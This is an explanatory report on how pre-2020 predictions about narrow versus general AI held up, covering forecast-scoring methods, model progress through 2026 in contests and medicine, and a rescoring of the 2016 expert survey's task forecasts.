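# Pre-2020 predictions about whether AI would stay specialised or become general, and how they held up

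## What narrow and general meant, and how a forecast is scored

Narrow AI is a computer system built or trained for one task or a few related tasks. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. Before 2020 nearly every AI system in use was narrow. Researchers, officials and commentators disagreed about whether AI would remain a collection of specialised tools for decades or whether a single system would be able to do almost any task. Enough time has passed to check many of their forecasts, but checking them is difficult because forecasters used terms loosely and few gave probabilities.

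### Narrow and general AI

The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, let alone drive a car. They compared such programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal can learn to build what the other builds, but a person who watches them can learn to build both.

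Officials used the words in much the same way. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, used "narrow AI" for work on specific applications such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It used "general AI" for a "notional future AI system" at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

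No general AI system existed, so people described what one would have to do. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, listed four tests. Three were a program passing for human in a half-hour conversation, a robot making coffee in a house it had never seen, and a robot earning a university degree. MIRI preferred the fourth, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which required a machine to be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. Such a machine might start as an office bookkeeper and, after some training, move to the legal department and then to the help desk. MIRI conceded that no single person could pass the entrance exams for a long list of occupations, and had in mind a machine that could learn each of them.

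By that standard, a bundle of narrow programs is not general, however many things it does. MIRI called such a bundle a "Kludge AI" and noted that it would be unable to apply what it learned in one area to another. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar distinction between skill and generality in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chess machines did not need the general abilities that people use to play chess, though it was natural to suppose they would, and what their builders learned carried over only to similar board games.

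There is still no settled vocabulary for narrow and general AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, covers schemes with only those two categories and also a five-level scale that starts at a single specialty and has separate levels for several domains and for most human domains. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contains the more radical objection that human intelligence is itself specialised and only looks general because people chose themselves as the standard. Old forecasts are hard to judge mostly because of systems that fall between narrow and general. A model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions is plainly not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but it may still fall well short of AGI. "General-purpose model" is a convenient term for one trained model that does many unrelated tasks, whether or not it counts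 as AGI.

### Four claims inside one sentence

"AI will stay narrow" sounds like one forecast. It can contain four, each of which can be right or wrong separately:

- Breadth: would one trained system do many unrelated tasks well?
- Method: would generality come from extending existing machine learning, or would it need new ideas?
- Form: would people use AI as many specialised services, or as general agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions towards a goal?
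- Date: when would a given level of ability arrive?

The National Science and Technology Council combined three of these claims in a paragraph and a footnote. The council wrote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, which had made it infeasible to extend one solution to general intelligence. It added that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow AI had made little progress, and that general AI was at least decades away. Claims about form were less common, and the most detailed is Eric Drexler's 2019 model of "comprehensive AI services".

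Much of the argument about method was over whether scaling neural networks would ever produce breadth. A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, each of which combines several input numbers into one output and passes it to other units. Adjustable numbers called parameters control how the units do this. To train the network, a developer runs it on many examples while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters so that the outputs score better against a stated objective. The developer then tests the network on examples it has not seen. Scaling means training with more parameters, more data and more computing power.

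Experts who expected AI to become general disagreed about how that would happen, so a forecast could be right about the outcome and wrong about how it came about. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces three answers that researchers gave when officials asked what would signal that general AI was near. Some expected narrow systems to widen gradually until one system covered many loosely defined tasks. Others looked for a single method to replace several separate ones. A third group looked for a breakthrough on a specific problem such as transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to help with another.

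An invented forecast shows why these claims need separate scores. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2017: "AI will stay narrow. In 2024 translation, programming help and exam questions will each need a separately trained system, and no machine will be able to do every office job." The breadth claim was wrong, since by 2024 millions of people were using single language models for all three tasks. The date claim was right, because no machine could do every office job in 2024. The researcher took no position on method or form. A single grade of "half right" would hide which claim was right, which was wrong and which were never made.

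### Verdicts and the surprise rule

Few old forecasts specified how to test them, so scoring them requires a rule for what counts as being right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses a good one. The essay looks back on a debate that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2008 about how suddenly AI would improve. For each disagreement, it compares how surprised a believer in each view would have been by what happened next.

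One example is Cyc, a project to build an intelligent machine by entering an enormous store of facts by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. Cyc still has customers, and nobody can prove that the approach will never recover, so Hanson's view is not strictly false. But machine learning later overtook Cyc at nearly everything, which would have surprised someone who believed Hanson far more than someone who believed Yudkowsky. For that reason, the essayist scored this one in Yudkowsky's favour.

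Scoring a forecast means comparing the probabilities that rival views gave to an event. If one view gave the event an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%, and it happens, that favours the first view by four to one. If both gave it 80%, the event doesn't help us choose between them, even if the prediction looks impressive in hindsight.

The rule gives each claim one of five verdicts. A claim held up if events would have surprised someone who believed it clearly less than someone who believed its rival, and it failed if the reverse is true. It partly held up if only some of its content was right, such as the direction of a change but not the size. It is still open if its date has not come or the evidence is thin. It is too vague to score if fair-minded people who knew everything that happened could still disagree about whether it was right.

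The rival should be a view that somebody held at the time, or a plain baseline such as "things go on as before", because a scorer who invents the rival afterwards can make it as foolish as they like. This also limits the credit for safe forecasts. The Council put the range of expert opinion on AGI's arrival at 2030 to centuries away, so the hypothetical researcher's claim about office jobs in 2024 held up but gets very little credit, because it had hardly any serious opponents.

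Scoring a forecast still requires judgement. One reader of the essay replied that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still seriously dispute it after its time has passed.

### Medians and Brier scores

Researchers usually report the median of a survey's answers, which is the one in the middle. In AI surveys, this is mostly the year by which the middle respondent sees a 50% chance of some event. If five researchers answer 2030, 2035, 2050, 2090 and "never", the median is 2050, but an average can't be calculated because of the "never". In one survey that the White House officials cited, half of the respondents thought human-level general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, so the median was about 2040. The middle respondent gave even odds that it would come sooner, so an arrival in 2030 would not by itself show that respondent to be wrong. People often misread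 such a median as a prediction that the event will happen in that year.

Where forecasters gave probabilities, arithmetic can do some of the scoring. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the standard measure for use at the US Weather Bureau. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

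Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three made-up forecasts show how the scoring works.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that. Nearly all of the penalty came from B. If the forecaster had been certain of B, the score would have been 0.35, worse than saying 50% every time.

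Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and announces a probability of q has an expected score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 0.7. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

Brier's original scale is twice as long, because he counted the gap for rain and the gap for no rain separately. On that scale, a constant 50% scores 0.5. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, against a baseline of 0.42 for a forecaster who said "30% chance of rain" every time, which was the true frequency. Muehlhauser (2019) warned in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who forecast sports or the weather may get better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their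 questions are easier. He was studying old forecasts for a philanthropic funder, and he found that long-range forecasters seldom stated a probability. Forecasts without one can't be given a Brier score, so this report judges them using only the five verdicts.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to scoring old forecasts. Muehlhauser compared two forecasts for the year 2000. One, from 1977, was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone can check. The other, from 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, so people quoting the 1964 forecast can make it look prescient or silly, depending on what they want to show.

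Selective quotation also makes forecasts harder to score. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) shows that the best-known examples of early hype are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in some face-to-face services, so it is not clear that he was forecasting general AI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser also noticed that writers select which forecasts to cite, listing the hits if they think long-range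 forecasting works and the misses if they think it hopeless. The essay on Hanson and Yudkowsky tries to limit this selection by choosing one collection of documents in advance and going through the predictions in it.

Some forecasts can be wrong only if the event happens too early. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) counts such a prediction as accurate if the event has not happened before that year, even if it never happens. Brooks predicted people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony there no earlier than 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he called those dates "wildly optimistic" but still expected to mark them as "not wrong". He is open about this, and for some events he also gave a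 "by" date, so those forecasts can be wrong if the event comes too early or too late. The Council's phrase about general AI, "not for at least decades", can be refuted only by an early arrival, so it will look correct every year until general AI arrives.

People also change their definitions of intelligence after machines meet them. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Once such programs existed, people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists arithmetic, memory and theorem proving among the other abilities that were dropped as indicators once machines did them better than people. Sceptics can change a definition to avoid admitting that a machine has done what they said it could not. But the change can also reflect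 a real discovery about how a task can be done. Allen Newell and his co-authors allowed in 1958 that there might be some trick to chess, as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, and chess programs did later succeed with such a method.

It is safest to score a forecast by what its words meant when it was written, and to state any later change in meaning openly. Brooks did this with driverless taxis. In 2019 he insisted that "driverless" ruled out a human operating the car remotely. By 2026 the companies running such taxis had staff who could intervene remotely, and he agreed to count those services anyway, which made his forecast easier to prove wrong.

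## What happened after 2019 to specialised and general systems

Between 2019 and 2026, single language models took over many tasks that had each needed a separate system. Some fields continued to use only specialised systems, and in medicine these still outperform general ones in some direct comparisons. Whether an old forecast held up usually depends on how far these changes had gone by a particular year.

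### One model, many tasks

In 2019, a developer who wanted a program to answer questions about documents would normally collect thousands of questions with correct answers and train a network to imitate them. For translation, the developer would have to collect different examples and train again. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They wanted to see how many tasks a network could learn from ordinary web text, without anyone preparing examples for each one.

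Their model, GPT-2, is a language model: a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the passage and s₁ to sₙ are its tokens. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make real text more probable. Some web pages give a French phrase followed by its English meaning, and a network that can translate will predict the English better, so it can learn translation without explicit instruction. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough network would learn many tasks this way.

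The user still has to specify the task. A single-task system only needs to learn p(output | input), while a general one needs to learn p(output | input, task). With GPT-2, the task is part of the input text. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article. To get a translation, they wrote several English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign. Changing the task this way, without changing the model's parameters, is called prompting.

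GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million documents. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 89 for people. Its score equalled or beat those of three of four comparison systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. Its other results were mostly poor. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for purpose-built systems, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

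However, the largest version answered about five times as many factual questions as the smallest. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, so anyone who made a forecast later that year could already see one network attempting many tasks. A correct forecast that AI would become more general therefore deserves more credit if it was made in 2016 than in December 2019.

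The next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it and tested it on over two dozen language datasets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave it each task as text, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt. It scored 85 on CoQA with examples and 81.5 with only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it got 71.2% right, beating systems that were trained specifically for the task and also had to answer from memory. It could do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that people found hard to tell from human-written ones. It did poorly on some other reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

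By mid-2020, one trained network could do many unrelated language tasks, and a few of them as well as specialised systems could. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) attributes the improvement to scaling the data, the model and the computation together.

### Following instructions and reasoning

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which was not always what the user wanted. Given an exam question, for example, it might produce a second question instead of an answer, because web pages that contain one exam question often contain another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples.

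OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

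The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. More important for breadth, InstructGPT could often follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although the fine-tuning data contained very few of either. It still made things up. On tasks that called for using only information in the prompt, it added other information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

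In November 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned a later model of the same family in much the same way and put it on a free website as ChatGPT. This was a small technical step, but it gave people who could not program one model for writing letters, fixing code and explaining tax rules, and many of them used it that way.

Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers added reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code, so people don't have to rank the answers. Training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

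*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. Its first attempt, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now also covers DeepSeek's work, explains how the company fixed this. DeepSeek first trained the model hard on reasoning in a few subjects with checkable answers. It then restored the model's general abilities in two steps. It fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples that combined its best reasoning with ordinary tasks, then ran a last round of reinforcement learning that covered all kinds of requests and rewarded responses people would prefer.

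### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a system specialised for a contest, with the general model that followed it. The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming competition for school students. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 extra training on programming problems and adding a procedure its engineers had designed for the event.

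The procedure split each problem into its separately marked parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the human contestants. Submitting 50 candidate solutions at random would have scored about 156, so the hand-built selection method added nearly 60 points.

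OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general reasoning model, without splitting them into parts. OpenAI generated about a thousand attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Some of the engineers' tricks had emerged during o3's training. For instance, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program that was certain to be right and compared its outputs with those of the faster program it would submit.

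OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a competition website where a higher rating means stronger play:

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, with no hand-built procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

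Specialisation raised o1's score by more than 500 points. o3, a stronger general model, then scored another 500 points higher without it. But o3 also had more training, so the comparison does not show whether a hand-built procedure would have improved o3 too. o3 attempted the IOI problems after the contest, although its training data ended before the contest and OpenAI searched that data for the problems.

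Google DeepMind made a similar change in mathematics, and faster. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it used two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

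A year later the company entered a version of its general model, Gemini, with a reasoning mode called Deep Think. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that it solved five problems and scored 35 points. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs but did not examine the system.

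That version of Gemini had a good deal of specialised help. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that it had extra training on mathematical reasoning, access to a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. But Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, said that Deep Think could reach the same score without the Olympiad material or the hints. OpenAI reported the same result in the same year from a model that it said used no Olympiad-specific context. The specialised systems of 2024 were not wholly narrow, because DeepMind had used a fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training.

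Two months after the mathematics result, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of the same general model, Deep Think, had also reached gold-medal level in programming. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could not have entered that contest because they were built for mathematics.

Hand-built methods remained useful for improving the results of weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and added a system that generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. The system, which is close to the one OpenAI had built for o1-ioi, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI. *Post-Training Language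 Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the training, using selected problems and artificial reasoning examples, and adds repeated correction of the program during the contest. Its developers used the 2025 IOI to choose among methods, so the 2026 contest is the fairer test of that system.

### Medicine

Medicine is a harder case for general models, because specialised models have more private or technical material to learn from and wrong answers do more harm. The evidence there is also more mixed.

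A study published in June 2026 by the NYU neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues found that three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) did better than two AI tools built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on three sets of questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study's design and the dispute that followed. The first two sets contained 500 questions in total from two public benchmarks, and three AI models judged the responses. After reviewers objected that general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, the researchers added a third set of 100 questions based on what doctors had really asked. Three doctors rated each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it.

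OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had earlier asked for access to its system for their own medical AI. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. UpToDate complained that the study had a small sample and that outsiders could not reproduce it. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who did the rating.

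The blinded ratings of answers to real questions are the best evidence in this dispute, and two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed thought so too. One, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, noted that such ratings favour general models because those models write more fluently. Neither study measured whether patients did better. The other expert, the physician Adam Rodman, uses the specialised system OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

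Test scores in psychiatry fit that division of labour. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) tested MedGemma, a version of Google's small open model Gemma 3 with extra medical training. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. It was among the best at multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, compared with about 96% for the leading general models.

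Specialised models outperform general ones more clearly on medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma outperformed substantially larger general models on image tasks. The most expensive general model in the comparison cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. This advantage may not extend to rare types of scan. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) finds that medical models generalise poorly to them and that general models are a workable alternative.

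*GastroGPT* describes the largest win on record for a specialised system over general ones. A blinded panel of experts scored its gastroenterology language model at 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. This win is also one of the least informative, because the test used only ten simulated cases and the general models are now several generations old.

Developers made most of these specialised models by training general models further. *Medmarks* (2026), a benchmark suite, compares medical models with the general models they were made from, and most improved with the medical training. MedGemma lost only a little on general tests. Before 2020, a "specialised medical AI" meant a system built for one medical task. By 2026 it could mean a general-purpose model with a few extra rounds of training. Forecasters who expected medicine to use specialised AI were therefore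 right, but they probably did not expect it to be made from general models.

### General models in late 2026

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out commands that the model writes. The software adds the result of each command to the text, and the model continues from there until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Clicking through a website and editing a company's code then become kinds of text prediction too, which is how one model could go from answering questions to doing office work.

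In September 2026 one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that would each have been a separate research project in 2019. OpenAI was offering it for software engineering, web browsing, operating a computer, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games and keeping notes on them in a notation of its own.

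The reliability of AI systems, meaning how often they get a task right, has improved more slowly than their breadth, meaning how many kinds of task they can do. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on a test of routine business workflows by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), but it scored 69%, which is lower than a company would accept from an employee.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it will finish a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real figure may be higher. But compounding explains how a model can do very well on exam questions and still be a poor choice for a week of unsupervised work.

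R&D World describes an experiment that gave AI agents six days and a budget of $3,000 to do research on their own. The agents showed impressive breadth, reviewing the literature, writing code, running experiments and producing papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

Controlling robots is the furthest from what language models learned in training, but developers now test general models on it. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 test, language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks.

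How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its own tests that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the body. The general model then decides what to do and a narrow system does the moving, a mixture that few of the pre-2020 forecasts described.

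### What stayed specialised

Protein structure prediction is still a task for specialised systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. For many proteins, its predictions are nearly as accurate as those from laboratory methods that can take months. It cannot discuss its predictions or do anything else. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, so there is little need for it to predict structures itself.

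Chess engines have also stayed specialised. Stockfish, a free program, examines millions of positions a second and evaluates them with a small neural network trained only on chess. On an ordinary laptop, it is far stronger than any human player. A general model would cost much more per move.

Some of Brooks's dated predictions were about driverless taxis, which run on software that companies such as Waymo develop for driving. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computers, and its makers have to show that it is safe in a particular city. Both requirements favour a system that does one thing and that engineers can test thoroughly.

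Medical devices provide the best count of specialised AI, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. The list had 1,451 entries at the end of 2025, of which 1,104 (76%) were in radiology. The update of 4 September 2026 contains 1,614, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a July 2026 study that found the same concentration in fields that rely on images, and very few devices in many other busy specialties.

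In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 FDA authorisations of AI-based medical devices and found no language models among them. The most common use was measuring things in images. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the FDA had still not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026.

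This is strong evidence that specialised AI survived, but it also partly reflects regulation. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, and a company can test a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans much more easily than a model that will respond to anything. The list is also incomplete, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, the agency plans to start marking devices that use foundation models, which are large models with broad training.

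Doctors did not wait for authorised devices before using AI. Spichak reports that more than 80% of American physicians use AI tools in their practice, and many hospitals are introducing chatbots built on general models. Hospitals often use both narrow AI and general-purpose models, so a forecast that they would use either one has come true.

### Whether current models count as AGI

By 2025 few people disputed that one model could do many unrelated tasks. They disputed whether that amounted to general AI.

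Those who say that AGI has arrived usually compare the models with individual people. They point out that no one person can win a medal in mathematics, program in a dozen languages and answer questions about rare diseases. They think it unfair to demand perfection from a machine, since people also make mistakes and have gaps in their knowledge. In their view, critics keep raising the standard, as earlier critics did with chess.

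Those who disagree tend to compare the models with a competent employee. A new bookkeeper learns the firm's habits over several months, notices when something looks wrong and eventually needs little supervision. Current agents are much less dependable over that long, and the failed research papers are the kind of result these critics have in mind. Some developers have also written as if AGI were still ahead. In July 2025 Luong and Lockhart, whose model had just outscored most of the world's best young mathematicians, wrote that future agents would help advance human knowledge "on the path to AGI".

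Others think the question is badly posed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects that human intelligence is specialised too. The graded scales that *Defining AI Agents* covers support a milder version of this view, since they allow a model to be well past a single specialty and still short of most human domains.

Whether current AI counts as general depends heavily on which of the tests MIRI listed in 2013 is used as the definition. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen remains difficult, judging by Anthropic's robot tests. The result on Nilsson's employment test is mixed. Current models know a good deal about both bookkeeping and legal work on the first day, which is more than Nilsson asked. They are worse at doing the job dependably for months, which he took for granted.

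A forecast of "AGI by 2026" is too vague to score unless the forecaster defined AGI. The forecast held up if AGI meant one system that could handle questions and short tasks in most academic and office subjects, but failed if it meant a machine that could replace most office workers without supervision. The 2016 survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The limits of current robotics alone rule that out.

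## The 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 separate tasks

In 2016 several hundred machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Most of their dates have now passed. They came close to predicting how many of the tasks AI would be able to do by 2026, but did badly at predicting which ones.

### How the survey worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the survey's results. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) answered in May and June 2016. Most worked in universities.

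The survey is best known for its question about high-level machine intelligence, but it also asked about 32 tasks that its organisers called narrow. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. Each respondent saw a random four, so only 24 to 52 people considered each task. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This definition is a sensible way to ask what technology can do, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because a task that nobody has tried may still be feasible.

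For each task, half of the respondents gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should have agreed but often didn't. For writing a high school history essay that would earn high grades, respondents who gave years forecast a 50% chance within 7 years. Those who gave probabilities forecast a 25% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20.

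In the version that asked for years, the median forecast for a 50% chance was ten years or less for 28 of the 32 tasks, so those forecasts came due by the middle of 2026. In the version that asked for probabilities, only 16 tasks had reached 50% at ten years. Grace and colleagues had no clear guidance on which version to trust, so they fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves from both groups. This pushed eight tasks past the ten-year mark, leaving the paper with only 20 within it. Some only just crossed it, such as imitating a particular pop star, which went from 10 years to 10.8. Beating the best Go players after no more practice games than those players have played went from 8.5 years to 17.6.

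### Two scorings in 2023

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a lab could build the system within a year, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years. Counting only public achievements, he judged that AI had achieved 10 tasks. He estimated from the median forecasts that respondents had expected about 9.

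The respondents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Levermore also tested how the score would have changed if the respondents had been more optimistic, or less optimistic, about every task.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 |
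| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The respondents had the general pace about right, but it is much less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. The shuffled score comes from a single random draw, and on Levermore's figures the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 successes out of 32) would have scored 0.22. So the dates for individual tasks added almost nothing to a good guess about the total.

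Levermore's method made the respondents look less accurate, because he rounded most of their forecasts down to the nearest probability they had stated. A task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%. Six of the 24 tasks he put at 10% had happened, and the rounding explains part of the gap between that 25% and the 10% forecast.

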